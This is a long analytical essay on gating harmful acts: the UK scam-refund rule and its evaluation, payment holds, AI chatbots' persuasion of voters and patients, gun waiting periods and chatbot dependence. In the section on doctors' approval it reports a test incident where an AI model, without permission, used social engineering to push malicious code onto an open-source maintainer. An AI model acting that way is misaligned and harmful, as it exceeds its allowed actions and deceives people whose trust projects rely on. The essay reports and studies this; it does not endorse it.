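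Poa's opt-out would respect people's choices, but a scammer could coach his victim to use it. Relying on choices people make before a scammer reaches them would be safer. Singapore's banks let customers lock part of their savings against online transfers, and about 589,000 had done so by June 2026. Someone who locks her savings, or gives her bank the name of a daughter to ring, may be angry about the obstacle later, when she is in a hurry to pay a stranger, but the bank would be following instructions she gave when nobody was deceiving her.

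## What happened when UK banks had to refund scam victims

A bank that holds suspicious payments has to pay staff to investigate them, and it annoys customers whose payments were genuine. If victims bear the losses from scams, the bank has little financial reason to hold payments. The UK changed this incentive on 7 October 2024, when it began requiring banks and other payment firms to refund most victims of APP fraud.

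### The refund rule

The rule covers transfers between UK accounts by individuals, very small businesses and charities. The maximum refund is £85,000 per claim, and the sending and receiving banks each pay half. The Paypers reported an earlier plan for a maximum of £415,000. The lower limit still covers more than 95% of the value of eligible losses, according to Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026), which the Payment Systems Regulator commissioned.

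If Doreen had reported the scam on Tuesday afternoon, her bank would have had two hours to tell the receiving bank and normally five business days to refund her. It could have deducted up to £100 from the refund, unless a vulnerability had made it harder for her to protect herself. The two banks would have paid about £3,000 each.

A bank can refuse a refund if the customer was grossly negligent, for example by ignoring a clear warning that the payment was probably a scam. The rule also excludes payments abroad, payments to cryptocurrency exchanges and most payments to another account in the customer's own name. Victims must report the scam within 13 months of the last payment.

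Many large banks already refunded scam victims under a voluntary code that began in 2019. Members of the code refunded 68% of the money their customers lost in 2023, compared with 17% for most other firms. But the code generally made only the victim's bank pay, not the bank that held the thief's account.

### Why the rule encourages gates

The Payment Systems Regulator's *APP scams* (2022), which proposed the refund rule, described the aim as "good incentives to prevent scams" and left the method to the firms. The rule does not require banks to hold payments or show warnings.

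In a hypothetical example, a bank's customers send scammers £10 million a year, and its accounts receive £6 million from victims at other banks. If the rule covers all these payments, the bank owes half of each sum, or £8 million in total. Software that stops a quarter of the payments saves the bank £2 million a year, so it is worth buying if it costs less than that. The saving is the same whether the bank blocks a payment or persuades the customer to cancel it.

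The rule also makes ineffective warnings less useful to banks. Under the voluntary code, a bank could refuse a refund if the customer had not taken enough notice of a warning, so a warning that failed to stop the payment could still save the bank money. Now the bank has to show gross negligence, and firms reject only about 3% of claims by value because the customer was not careful enough.

This incentive has two weaknesses. A bank pays for the scams it misses but owes little or nothing for the genuine payments it stops, so it may stop too many genuine payments. And because the banks share the cost of refunds, a sending bank saves at most £50 by preventing a £100 scam. Members of the old code had been refunding about £68 of every £100, so they may now have less financial reason to stop outgoing scams.

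Receiving banks, however, went from paying almost none of the refunds to paying half. That gives them a strong reason to look for mule accounts, which a scammer cannot hide by coaching the victim.

### What the firms did

Frontier Economics collected data from 23 firms, which handle about 95% of transfers over Faster Payments, the system that carries most UK bank transfers. It found that 20 had increased their monitoring of outgoing payments since April 2023. About 15 had changed their warnings, around 12 had more contact with customers about suspicious payments, and eight had introduced holds or pauses. Six of those eight had been outside the voluntary code. The counts are approximate because Frontier Economics sorted the firms' written answers into categories itself.

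One firm outside the code expected its annual scam losses to rise from a relatively small amount to £15 million or £20 million. Its chief executive led a review, and the firm introduced new fraud-detection models, a system for holding and releasing payments, closer monitoring of incoming money and clearer warnings. The firm told the consultants that the financial risk was its main reason for investing. Its losses were about half the forecast.

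By contrast, a large bank that had signed up to the code said it had already planned its changes to outgoing payments, but that sharing the cost of refunds had strengthened the case for detecting mule accounts.

Publicity seems to have mattered much less than money. Since October 2023 the regulator has published figures comparing how well firms prevent scams and refund victims. Most firms had to be prompted to discuss these figures, and Frontier Economics found no clear sign that customers left the worst performers.

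### How much losses fell

The consultants tested whether scams became less costly after the rule by comparing October 2024 to September 2025 with April to December 2023. They counted each scam in the month the victim paid, and treated the months between the two periods as preparation time for firms.

Recent scams are more likely to be missing from the data because some victims have not yet noticed them. The consultants therefore counted only losses that victims reported within six months, which made up 80% of the reported value for the 2023 period. They also adjusted for the summer peak in losses. The 2023 period includes the whole summer but not January to March, so an unadjusted comparison would exaggerate the fall.

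On this basis, losses fell by about 21%, or £6.1 million a month (£73 million a year). Other plausible choices of preparation period gave monthly falls of £5.5 million to £7.0 million. Losses also fell from £181 to £116 for every £1 million sent, so a drop in the use of bank transfers does not explain the result.

The number of scam payments fell less, from about 39,600 a month to 34,700. It rose again in spring and summer 2025, mainly because of scams involving smaller sums, such as sales of goods that never arrive.

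Firms' other costs rose by an estimated £44 million to £56 million a year, including £31 million to £42 million for detecting and preventing fraud. Their total spending on refunds did not change, because losses fell while the share refunded rose from 54% to 65%. If losses had stayed at the 2023 level, refunding 65% of the extra £73 million would have cost about £47 million. Spending on prevention may therefore have roughly paid for itself, if it caused the whole fall in losses.

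The overall balance depends on two assumptions about scams that the main estimate does not cover:

| Yearly effect | £ million |
|---|---|
| Fall in measured scam losses | +73 |
| Firms' added costs | −44 to −56 |
| **Balance** | **+17 to +29** |
| If scams that take longer to report fell by as much | +18 |
| If the rule caused all the growth in scam payments abroad | −39 |
| **Balance with both assumptions** | **−4 to +8** |

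Frontier Economics thinks the true balance is probably positive, because AI and the growth of online payments would otherwise have increased fraud. That is plausible, but nobody can observe what would have happened without the rule. The table also omits victims' distress, which would favour the rule, and inconvenience to honest customers, which would count against it. The regulator forecast that friction and delays would cost consumers £6 million to £25 million a year. Subtracting that forecast would put the balance between −£29 million and +£2 million.

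The extra £18 million is also doubtful. The consultants argue that firms have at least as much reason to stop scams that take longer to report, because the sums are larger. But the average investment scam may take as long as 18 months to report, according to data from Refundee, a company that handles victims' claims. Many victims of these scams could miss the 13-month deadline, and the banks would then owe them nothing under the rule.

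### Why other figures show a rise

UK Finance, the trade body, recorded APP losses that were 19% higher in 2025 than in 2024, which seems to contradict the evaluation. But it counts a loss when the bank closes the claim, so the 2025 figure can include payments made before the rule began. For example, if someone paid into a fake investment in March 2024 and her bank closed the claim in September 2025, UK Finance would count the loss in 2025.

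As a check, the consultants regrouped their data by claim date and left out investment scams. The level and trend then broadly matched those in the trade body's data, so the two sets of figures are compatible.

Late reporting is a weaker explanation for the newest figures. Business Quarter's *UK payment fraud losses reach £659.5m* (2026) reports that APP losses in the first half of 2026 were £316 million, up 22% on a year earlier, and that cases rose by 25% to 138,345. Credit Connect's *£629.3m stolen by fraudsters in 2025* (2025) reports that cases fell by 8% in the first half of 2025.

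About 69% of the 2026 cases were purchase scams, which victims usually notice when the goods fail to arrive. Losses to advance fee scams, in which the victim pays a fee or deposit for something that never comes, rose by 73% to £34 million. This rise made up about a quarter of the total increase. Many of these payments were probably made after the evaluation's data ended in September 2025.

Open Banking payments, which are transfers from a bank account started through another app, show a similar pattern. Open Banking reports that the number of frauds was low in early 2025 but had risen back towards its historic level by early 2026, while the number of payments also grew. The first year's fall may therefore have been partly temporary. But the trade body's figures include foreign payments and larger companies, which the refund rule doesn't cover, so they can't show how much of the improvement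 has been lost.

### Whether the rule caused the fall

The rule applied to every firm at once, which left no similar group of UK firms without it for comparison. Frontier Economics instead looked at which firms improved most. It measured scam money as a share of all the money each firm sent or received:

| Change in the rate | Five firms with the highest rates in 2023 | Five firms with the lowest rates in 2023 |
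|---|---|---|
| Scam money received | Down 52% to 94% | From no fall to down 23% |
| Scam money sent | Down 43% to 88% | From down 36% to up 64% |

This fits the idea that the rule worked by making scams expensive for firms, since the worst performers had the most to lose. But firms with poor controls also have the most room to improve, and they might have caught up anyway as customers complained and other regulators put pressure on them.

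Chance could produce the same pattern through regression to the mean, the tendency of extreme results to be followed by more ordinary ones. Suppose a small firm usually receives £1 million a year from scams, but a gang happens to open many accounts there in 2023 and the total reaches £3 million. If the gang leaves, the firm's figure will fall by two-thirds even if its controls stay the same. Regression to the mean is more likely here because the consultants chose some firms for the study based on their high scam rates in an earlier dataset.

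Chance is unlikely to explain everything. Relative to their size, the worst firms had received roughly 25 to 40 times as much scam money as the best, and such a large gap probably reflects weak controls as well as bad luck. Regression to the mean at individual firms also doesn't readily explain a 21% fall across the whole market. But a downward trend might explain part of that fall, since UK Finance's figures for consumer losses had already dropped from £485 million in 2022 to £460 million in 2023.

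An individual firm's figures can also overstate the benefit to the public. If one firm closes its mule accounts and the criminals open new ones elsewhere, that firm's figures improve but people lose just as much. A smaller firm told the consultants that fraudsters it blocked could keep opening accounts at other firms, and called the problem "endless".

The interviews offer better evidence about incentives. The large bank in the old code said the rule had changed its priorities for incoming money, where its liability was new, but not its plans for outgoing payments, where it already gave refunds. A general push against fraud would explain that difference less easily. But the bank was describing its own motives, and it said it might have turned its attention to mule accounts even without the rule.

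The regulator could have learned more by introducing the rule at different times for different firms. But scammers might then have moved to firms not yet covered, which would have made the rule look more effective than it was.

### What the evaluation cannot separate

The 21% fall does not show the effect of payment holds alone, because firms also added monitoring, warnings and phone calls over the same period, and some of these work by changing the victim's mind. The law allowing longer payment holds took effect on 30 October 2024, about three weeks after the refund rule. More firms also had to start checking payees' names in October 2023 and October 2024. Both changes were outside the evaluation's scope.

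Comparing the eight firms that added holds with the others would not show whether the holds caused any improvement. Most of the eight had been outside the voluntary code, and firms outside it tended to have the highest fraud rates, so their results could also have improved for the other reasons.

The evaluation provides reasonable evidence that liability led firms to do more about fraud, but weaker evidence that these efforts reduced losses. It is therefore more useful for deciding who should pay for fraud than for deciding which defence a bank should buy.

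### Payments abroad and cryptocurrency

Scammers can avoid the refund rule by asking for a payment it does not cover. The man who rang Doreen could have told her to open an account at a cryptocurrency exchange, send £6,000 there and then transfer the cryptocurrency to him. Her bank would have seen a payment to her own account at a well-known company. Under the rule, neither her bank nor the exchange would have owed her anything.

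Losses have risen sharply through both of the main routes that the refund rules don't cover. Frontier Economics estimates that consumers' losses from authorised push payments abroad grew from £21 million in 2023 to £60 million in 2025, and that losses from payments to crypto exchanges grew from about £59 million to £153 million.

Losses on foreign payments are the stronger evidence of displacement, because they had been fairly stable from 2020 to 2023. They then grew by £39 million, equal to more than half of the £73 million fall in the main estimate. But these figures cover closed claims, so some of the payments happened before the rule.

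Crypto losses had been rising since the spring of 2023, before the regulator settled the final details of the rule, and crypto itself was growing. The estimate is also scaled up to the whole market from only 13 firms, which handle 56% of Faster Payments transactions.

The estimated £73 million fall already takes many of the crypto payments into account, so subtracting the £94 million rise in crypto losses from it would count those payments twice. If the figures are comparable, scam payments to ordinary UK accounts must have fallen by more than £73 million to offset that rise. Gates on ordinary transfers would then have worked better than a £73 million fall implies, but scammers would also have recovered more of their income by other routes.

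Most of the people Frontier Economics interviewed thought at least some fraud had moved elsewhere. Some firms have responded by blocking or restricting payments to crypto exchanges, even though the rule does not make them pay for those losses. They mentioned wanting to protect customers and keep their trust.

The incentive can fail even for payments the rule covers. Grant Thornton, an accountancy and consulting firm, says payment firms serving other businesses often pass the cost of refunds on to those clients. Firms that do this have less reason to improve their own gates, and scammers may target them.

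### Recovering the money

Banks usually fail to recover most of a payment once it has been sent. In the rule's first year, sending firms recovered 16% of the value of eligible claims and got some or all of the money back in 28% of cases. Large banks that had belonged to the voluntary code recovered 19% of the value, compared with 5% to 6% at small firms, perhaps because the large banks had more practice at tracing payments. There are no comparable figures from before the rule, so it's unclear whether recovery has improved.

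The low recovery rate makes stopping a payment much more valuable than trying to get the money back. Two hours is a reasonable deadline for one bank to alert another, but Doreen's £6,000 had been converted into cryptocurrency within 35 minutes.

### Honest customers

Refunds might make people careless, because someone else bears the loss. Frontier Economics found no evidence of this. Banks refused few claims, but this is weak evidence that people stayed careful, because gross negligence is hard to prove and banks said they struggled to use it as grounds for refusal. Low awareness is a better reason to doubt that refunds made people careless. Only 24% of people surveyed in January 2025 knew about the policy, and people are unlikely to take more risks because of a refund they have never heard of. This could change as awareness grows.

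Customers could also lie about having been scammed. Firms rejected only 0.5% of claims by value for this reason, but a few suspected more false claims than they could prove.

There is much less evidence about how many genuine payments the new gates stopped. Frontier Economics found that friction had increased in some cases, mainly for payments abroad or to crypto exchanges, and for customers whom firms considered risky or vulnerable. Use of Faster Payments kept growing. One Open Banking provider suggested that extra approval screens might make some people abandon payments, but the share of payments completed was broadly stable.

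Serious problems for a small number of people could easily go unnoticed in those figures, because they would barely affect the growth of a national payment system. To judge the gates properly, the regulator would need to know how many payments each firm stopped, how many of those were genuine, and how long the customers making genuine payments waited.

### Changes still under discussion

Refunds still depend heavily on the victim's bank. After the rule began, individual firms refunded between 21% and 94% of the money their customers lost, although differences in how firms record scams explain some of this range. One firm refused more than a quarter of claims because the customer had not been careful enough, while others never used that exception.

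In July 2026 the Payment Systems Regulator published a plan to review the policy, with a formal consultation due in December, according to Regulation Tomorrow (2026). The regulator had not published the consultation by 5 December.

The banks still want technology and phone companies to share the cost. In the first half of 2026, 58% of APP cases started on online platforms and 16% on phone networks, though each channel accounted for a third of the losses. UK Finance also wants marketplaces to verify sellers and provide secure ways to pay.

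The banks would benefit from sharing the cost of refunds, but they have a good argument for doing so with purchase scams. A bank sees only a small payment to a personal account, which looks like the payments in thousands of honest sales. The marketplace can see, for example, that the seller joined yesterday and has listed the same sofa in twelve cities, and it could hold the buyer's money until the sofa arrives. It would have more reason to do this if it had to pay part of each refund.

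## Harms with no payment to hold

A bank or marketplace can hold a scam payment because the money has to pass through it. If an AI instead persuades someone to change their vote, stop taking a medicine or attack a neighbour, there is no payment to hold.

### What a gate needs

Doreen's transfer was fairly easy to guard because it met four conditions. Sending the money was a distinct act. Her bank could stop it. The new payee and the large sum distinguished her payment from most ordinary ones. And a delay of a few days does little harm to most honest customers.

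A gate can work without a good signal if the delay is minor enough to impose on everyone. People could dismiss Twitter's read-first prompt in a second, but a bank that held every payment for four days would make people late with their rent.

Other acts meet fewer of the conditions:

| Act | Who could stop it | Possible signal | Cost of a short delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sending a large sum to a new payee | The bank | New payee, unusual amount | Usually small |
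| Voting | Nobody | None that officials may use | A lost vote |
| Getting a prescription | The doctor | Symptoms and medical history | Depends on the illness |
| Stopping treatment | Nobody | An uncollected prescription, weeks later | Longer side effects |
| Leaving a partner | Nobody | None | Danger, if the partner is violent |
| Buying a gun | The dealer | Weak, so every buyer waits | A few days without the gun |
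| Coming to depend on a chatbot | The chatbot company | Heavy use, which may be harmless | Loss of a useful tool |

### Voting

A vote is a distinct act, but nobody can hold it for review like a payment. The ballot is secret, so officials can't tell which votes a chatbot influenced. Even if they could, they would have to decide which reasons for voting are acceptable, and a government with that power could discard its opponents' votes.

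AI can change how people intend to vote. Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025), in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, ran experiments on the 2024 US presidential election, a Massachusetts ballot measure on psychedelics, and the 2025 national elections in Canada and Poland. Participants exchanged three to five rounds of messages with an AI that argued for one side. The effects were substantially larger than political adverts typically have, and roughly a third of the effect remained more than a month later.

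In the presidential experiment, over 2,000 Americans talked for about six minutes with a chatbot that favoured either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion* (Bailey and Torres, 2025) reports that the pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Harris on a 100-point scale. If two-thirds of that wore off, about 1.3 points would be left.

A 3.9-point shift in preference does not mean a 3.9% shift in votes, because someone who moves from 10 to 14 on a scale of support for Harris will still vote for Trump. According to Nature Asia (2025), participants also knew that the AI would try to persuade them, so the effect on real voters is unclear. Voters without that warning might be easier to persuade, or they might close the chat.

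Earlier evidence suggested that few people would respond to an advert for a political chatbot, but many already ask chatbots about politics on their own initiative. In a survey of 2,499 UK adults around the 2024 general election, the AI Security Institute, a government research body, found that 32% of chatbot users, equivalent to 13% of eligible voters, had used one to look for information relevant to their vote. If a slanted chatbot switched 2% of that group (an invented rate) from one candidate to the other, the margin would change by about half a percentage point, which would matter only in a very close race.

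Restricting the personal data that political chatbots can use would probably not weaken them much. Petrova (2025), in *AI can change political opinions*, reports that they persuade by presenting many factual claims, some of them invented, rather than by tailoring arguments to the voter. Requiring accuracy is a better idea, but it also has limits. Vargiu and Nai (2025), in *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, note that the chatbots' claims were less accurate when they supported right-wing positions, and that errors appeared even when researchers had told the AI to be truthful. Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* adds that the AIs were equally persuasive whether they told the truth or lied. Telling an AI to be truthful weakened its case for conspiracy theories, but a chatbot can find plenty of true things to say in favour of most candidates.

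The remaining defences act on voters' beliefs or on the persuader. Election officials can correct false claims about when and where to vote, because they know the answer. Independent testers could ask each major chatbot the same questions about every candidate and publish the errors before polling day. Governments can also regulate campaigns, for example by making them disclose when they pay for a chatbot. Some countries, including Poland, ban campaigning on the day before a vote. That stops last-minute persuasion, but one day is too short for the effect of earlier conversations to wear off.

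### Decisions that need a doctor's approval

A patient who wants a medicine because a chatbot recommended it usually has to convince a doctor first. The doctor can examine her, read her records and refuse to prescribe it.

But a persuaded patient can influence the doctor. *Directional AI Advice* (2026) reports a hospital trial that randomly gave some patients access to a chatbot. Doctors prescribed less to these patients in categories where overuse is well documented, and ordered more diagnostic tests for them. The doctors did not treat their other patients differently, which suggests the change came from what the patients with the chatbot knew and asked for.

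Those changes may have been good for patients. But the paper attributes their direction to the caution that developers train into chatbots, so a chatbot trained to promote a drug might push doctors the other way. Doctors also can't control whether patients take the tablets they prescribe, and patients with the chatbot said they were less likely to follow the doctor's advice, although the survey estimates were imprecise.

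An AI can also try to persuade the gatekeeper directly. The AI Security Institute's *What have we learnt about how AI systems can influence people?* (2026) describes an incident in the institute's own testing. While trying to solve a cybersecurity challenge, a model used social engineering (psychological manipulation) without permission to try to get the maintainer of an open-source project to accept malicious code. Requiring a second person to approve the code would help, because the AI would then have to deceive both people.

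### Decisions that need nobody's approval

A patient can stop taking tablets without anyone's approval. A pharmacist might notice weeks later that the patient has not collected the next packet and ask why, but the patient has a right to stop. Leaving a partner needs no approval either, and a compulsory wait could trap someone with a violent partner.

Many people say they act on a chatbot's advice about personal matters. In *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned UK adults to talk to a chatbot for 20 minutes about either their hobbies or a problem with their health, career or relationships. Two to three weeks later, the researchers asked whether participants had followed its advice. The trial began with 2,302 participants and used only GPT-4o. The researchers later enlarged it to 6,474 and added models from Meta and Google.

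The enlarged trial's results appear in 山下 (2026), *AIに人生相談、約8割が言われた通り行動 でも幸福度上がらず 英研究機関が6000人調査*, an article on the Japanese news site ITmedia. Between 74.6% and 79.3% of the people who had discussed a problem said they had followed the advice, compared with 55.4% of those who had talked about hobbies. More than 65% followed even high-stakes advice. After two to three weeks, the people who had discussed a problem were no happier than the hobby group.

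The trial is good evidence that people readily act on reasonable advice from an AI, but it does not show that four in five would do whatever a chatbot suggests. It did not test whether people would act on bad advice, because a filter checked every reply and replaced harmful ones, so the advice participants saw was mostly sensible. The researchers also relied on what participants told them, and some may have followed advice that matched what they already planned to do. The researchers had told participants to treat the chatbot's advice with caution, so the result suggests that a general warning is not enough to make most people ignore a chatbot.

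The advice may be worse outside a trial. The Oxford Internet Institute reports that people who used chatbots for medical decisions did no better than with traditional methods, and that the chatbots tended to give inaccurate and inconsistent information.

The filter in the trial by Luettgau and colleagues is also a gate, but it gates the advice rather than the decision. They trained it on examples graded by licensed clinicians, career coaches and relationship counsellors, and it classified replies as safe or harmful with 96% accuracy. Without the filter, 22 of the 2,302 participants in the first version of the trial would have seen at least one potentially harmful reply. At that rate, a million such conversations would expose about 9,600 people.

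A chatbot company could use a similar filter on medical advice, where professionals often agree about what is dangerous. The filter would be harder to use on advice such as "leave your husband", which could be terrible for one user and save another's life. It also offers no protection if the person running the chatbot wants to cause harm.

### Waiting periods for guns

Some violence requires a weapon, and a shop can delay handing it over. In *Handgun Waiting Periods Reduce Gun Deaths*, Luca, Malhotra and Poliquin (2017) studied American laws that make buyers wait, typically two to seven days. They compared changes in gun deaths between 1970 and 2014 in states that adopted these laws with changes in other states.

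The laws reduced gun homicides by an estimated 17%, or about 36 a year in an average state. Killings without guns did not rise significantly, so people do not seem to have switched to other weapons.

The federal Brady Act provided a second test. From 1994 to 1998, it imposed a five-day wait on 19 states without one, and gun homicides again fell by an estimated 17%. The Act also introduced background checks, but some states had instant checks without a wait, which helped the researchers separate the effect of waiting from that of the checks. The estimates are still open to dispute. An earlier study of the Act classified 16 states differently, and Luca and colleagues attribute their clearer result partly to correcting this. They also could not control for every other change in each state, such as changes in policing.

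Their evidence on suicide is weaker. Gun suicides fell by 7% to 11% over the full period, but this result did not hold up when the researchers allowed for a separate long-term trend in each state. Some of their estimates also suggested that people had partly switched to other methods.

Waiting periods for guns apply to every buyer, so they work without the dealer having to know who is angry or who has been talking to a chatbot. Most buyers lose only a few days, but the delay could be serious for someone who wants a gun for protection against a violent former partner.

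### Restricting the means of suicide

Means restriction makes it harder for people to access something they could use to kill themselves. *Effectiveness of suicide means restriction* (Steeg, Ledden and colleagues, 2025) examined 20 systematic reviews covering 179 studies and concluded that several kinds of restriction work.

The most useful results concern the overall suicide rate, which includes suicides by people who switch to another method. The higher-quality studies of one type of national ban found that the overall rate fell by 7% to 45%. These bans also worked better than licensing rules, which leave the products available to anyone with permission.

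The evidence on displacement is mixed. One review of restrictions at particular sites found that deaths there fell by 86% while deaths at nearby sites rose by 44%, with a net fall in deaths. Another analysis pooled seven studies and estimated a 46% rise at other sites. The rise was not statistically significant, but the interval ran from a 16% fall to a 154% rise, which is too wide to rule out substantial displacement.

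Steeg and colleagues rated 12 of the 20 reviews as critically low in quality, often because the reviewers had not published a plan in advance or listed the studies they left out. The underlying studies were mostly observational, so other changes could explain some of the falls. The evidence for gun restrictions was among the weakest, with small effects and serious limitations.

### Impulses and sustained persuasion

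None of this research tested people who were being deliberately manipulated. Luca and colleagues expect a wait to help because anger and suicidal impulses tend to pass. A false belief may persist, especially if someone keeps reinforcing it.

A five-day wait for a gun may give a man time to calm down if he tries to buy one just after discovering that his business partner has cheated him. But if someone has used a chatbot to spend two months convincing him that his partner is poisoning him, he is likely to be just as convinced after the wait, and he will have received five more days of messages.

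The wait might be too short for the belief to fade, even if the messages stopped. In the voter experiments, about a third of the effect remained after more than a month. Those experiments measured political opinions, so they are only a rough guide to how long a frightening belief about a neighbour would last.

Displacement could also be worse when a persuader is involved, because the persuader can suggest another way to do harm when one is blocked, just as a scammer can tell a victim to buy gold when the bank blocks a transfer. A person acting alone on impulse has to think of another way, and may give up.

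Some of the benefit of a waiting period for guns should still carry over from angry buyers to deceived ones, because the delay gives relatives, doctors or the police time to step in. The effect will depend on whether any of them knows that they need to, and a gun dealer who makes every customer wait has no particular reason to alert a deceived buyer's family.

The company that runs the chatbot may be the first to notice warning signs. Luettgau and colleagues mention high-profile allegations that conversations with AI contributed to psychotic episodes and suicides. In such cases, the company could refuse to continue a dangerous line of conversation and help the user contact a person. But ending the chat abruptly might be risky if the user is in distress and talking to nobody else.

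### Slow harms

Some harms build up over months of ordinary conversations. Someone might ask a chatbot whether to ring his sister, then whether to apply for a job, then whether his girlfriend is right for him. After a year he may feel unable to decide anything without it, even though no single question caused this.

People may not notice this happening. Cheng, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs as Oracles*, examined 68,000 prompts from public datasets and found that people increasingly treated chatbots as authorities on subjective personal questions between 2023 and 2026. The researchers also analysed 140,000 prompts donated by 52 people, many of whom had been unaware that they used AI this way and were unhappy about it when they saw the analysis. Showing people their own habits is a way to correct beliefs without judging whether any one answer was wrong. But 52 volunteers are a small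 group, and people who are unhappy with a habit may not change it.

Even practical uses of AI may harm people's social lives. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), 625 active ChatGPT users gave up AI assistants for either two weeks or one day. Most used AI mainly for productivity. Those who gave it up for two weeks became less lonely than the others, met more people in person and spent more time socialising. They were still less lonely two weeks after they started using AI again. Some said they had asked other people for help with tasks they would normally give to AI.

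The statistical evidence for an effect on loneliness was only moderate (p = 0.03), and participants knew which group they were in, which could have affected their answers. The trial does not show that AI had deceived or manipulated anyone, but it suggests that a break can help when there is no harmful act to block.

A chatbot company could build in breaks or limit daily use, but it would struggle to know who needs them. Banks can catch a series of small scam payments by adding them up, but total hours with a chatbot are a much weaker sign of harm, because a student finishing a thesis might use it as much as someone who has stopped seeing friends. The company also has a financial reason to keep people using its product. Limits that users set for themselves would avoid some of these problems, but people who don't notice their dependence are unlikely to set any.

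The erosion of shared facts is even harder to gate. If chatbots make different mistakes when they argue for different parties, two neighbours could each pick up dozens of small false beliefs about the other's side. A fact-checker would probably ignore most of them as too minor, and neither neighbour would have to repost or sign anything. Researchers could look for the problem by asking a random sample of adults the same factual questions every year and checking whether the answers of rival parties' supporters were growing further apart. To find out whether chatbots were the cause, they would also need a trial that varied how much people used them.

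## Estimating which defence holds up as AI persuasion grows

The expected loss from a scam is the product of five terms:

Expected loss = people reached × chance of belief × chance of acting on it × share of acts not stopped × loss per act

Suppose a gang reaches 100,000 people, 2% of them believe the story, half of those try to pay, and banks stop 70% of the payments. That leaves 300 payments. In 2025 the average fraudulent APP payment in UK Finance's data was about £1,110, so the gang would take about £333,000.

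If AI doubles the number of people reached and raises the chance of belief from 2% to 3% (also assumed), losses triple to about £1 million. Banks could bring losses back to their original level by stopping 90% of payments instead of 70%. Corrections could do the same by cutting the chance of belief from 3% to 1%.

| Term | How AI can raise it | What lowers it |
|---|---|---|
| People reached | Very cheap conversations | Removing scam adverts and accounts |
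| Chance of belief | Cloned voices, better stories | Prebunking, warnings, debunking |
| Chance of acting | Leading people through each step | Confirmation steps, live alerts |
| Share not stopped | Coaching, ordinary-looking payments | Payment holds, blocks on mule accounts |
| Loss per act | Requests matched to each victim's savings | Transfer limits, locked savings |

AI's effect on reach is the easiest to estimate in money. In Squire's simulated marketplace scam, the seller's side of the conversations cost less than half a cent per payment received with the four cheapest models. Scammers also need IDs to set up fake profiles, and insiders told Gressel and colleagues that these often cost $70 to $100. If a platform removes each profile after it has contacted 1,000 people (an assumed number), the ID adds 7 to 10 cents per person. If the platform removes it after 50, the ID adds $1.40 to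 $2. Quick removal can therefore keep outreach expensive even when the conversations cost almost nothing.

The terms also affect one another. The gangs in the romance-baiting study dropped unpromising targets to save labour. A gang using AI could keep them, but they would be less likely to believe the story or have money to send, so ten times the reach would bring in less than ten times the money. A more convincing story, by contrast, raises two terms at once, because victims are more likely to believe it and more willing to mislead their bank.

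### Fifty attempts on one person

AI also makes it easy to try the same person again. If each attempt has a 2% chance of deceiving someone, and the result of one doesn't change the odds of the next, then a person has a 36% chance (0.98^50) of seeing through 50 attempts. At that rate, 64% of people would be deceived at least once.

If a warning halves the chance of deception to 1% per attempt, 40% of people are still deceived. Halving is a generous assumption. The short notice about AI reduced attitude change by 48.1%, but this was measured in a single conversation about politics, minutes after people read the notice.

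With a gate, if each deceived person makes one payment and the bank stops 70% of such payments (assumed), 19% of people lose money. That looks much better than the warning, but partly because the calculation allows only one payment per person. Someone who faces 50 attempts may fall for several, and each resulting payment is another chance for the scammers to get past the bank.

This table shows the share of people who lose money at least once. Every input is assumed, including that everyone who is deceived tries to pay.

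| Defence | 50 attempts | 200 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 64% | 98% |
| Warning that halves the chance of deception | 40% | 87% |
| Gate that stops 70% of payments, judging each one separately | 26% | 70% |
| The same gate and the warning together | 14% | 45% |
| Gate that stops 70% and freezes the account at the first detection | 19% | 29% |

A gate that judges each payment separately protects less well against repeated attempts, just as a warning does. It does better here only because it stops 70% of payments, while the warning prevents 50% of deceptions.

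Freezing the account makes the larger difference. People then lose money only if the bank misses their first fraudulent payment, so the share who lose money can't rise above 30%, however many attempts the scammers make. A correction could have a similar lasting effect if people who discovered one scam became much harder to fool with the next, but the fraud lesson's effect had worn off within six months, which makes this seem less likely.

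### A test with hospital staff

Some people are easier to fool than others, so real attempts are not fully independent. Suppose half the population can never be fooled and the other half has a 4% chance of falling for each attempt. The average chance per attempt is still 2%, but after 50 attempts on each person, 44% of people have fallen for at least one, instead of the 64% expected if everyone had the same 2% chance.

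Data on phishing emails, which try to get people to click a harmful link or give away a password, can show how far off the simple calculation is. In *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, Ho, Mirian and colleagues analysed eight months of simulated phishing at a Californian health organisation with 19,789 employees. In the first month, 9.7% clicked the link, and by the eighth, 56% had clicked at least once. The simple calculation, which treats clicks as independent, would give about 65% based on the click rates for the emails, so it overestimates, but not by much.

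The wording of the email mattered far more than training. Only 1.8% of recipients clicked on a message about their Outlook password, while 30.8% clicked on one about a change to the holiday policy. Employees assigned to receive training whenever they clicked had a failure rate only 1.7 percentage points lower than those who got none. Over half the training sessions ended within ten seconds. A more convincing story can therefore raise a scammer's success rate by much more than this kind of training lowers it, and AI makes it easy to write and test many stories.

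Other workplace studies have found conflicting effects of training. Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun (2021), in *Phishing in Organizations*, followed more than 14,000 employees for 15 months and found that training people after they clicked did not make them more resilient and may have made some more susceptible. *Sustaining Cyber Awareness* (2025) reports that susceptibility fell by 52% in six to eight months at an organisation with over 1,300 employees. The emails in the Californian study varied so much in difficulty that a fall over time is weak evidence that training works unless an untrained group received the same messages. Even with the reduction reported in *Sustaining Cyber Awareness*, at least 35.5% of employees fell for at least one email, as would be expected with repeated attempts.

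Clicking a link is much easier than sending £6,000, so none of these rates can replace the assumed 2%. They are more useful as evidence of how risk builds up over repeated attempts.

### Several tries at the gate

A scammer who has deceived someone can also attempt more than one payment. If the bank misses 30% of fraudulent payments and judges each one independently, at least one of three attempts gets through 66% of the time (1 − 0.7³). If the bank freezes the account when it first detects fraud, that falls to 30%, because the scammer has to get the first payment through.

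Freezing also limits the damage when the bank misses the first payment. A victim who attempts three payments loses an average of 0.9 of them without freezing and about 0.42 with it.

Scam victims often pay more than once. In UK Finance's data, the average authorised push payment (APP) fraud case involved 1.85 payments in 2024 and 2.1 in 2025. Purchase scams averaged 1.5 payments, investment scams 3.8 and romance scams 9.7. These figures count only payments that went through, so victims must have attempted more.

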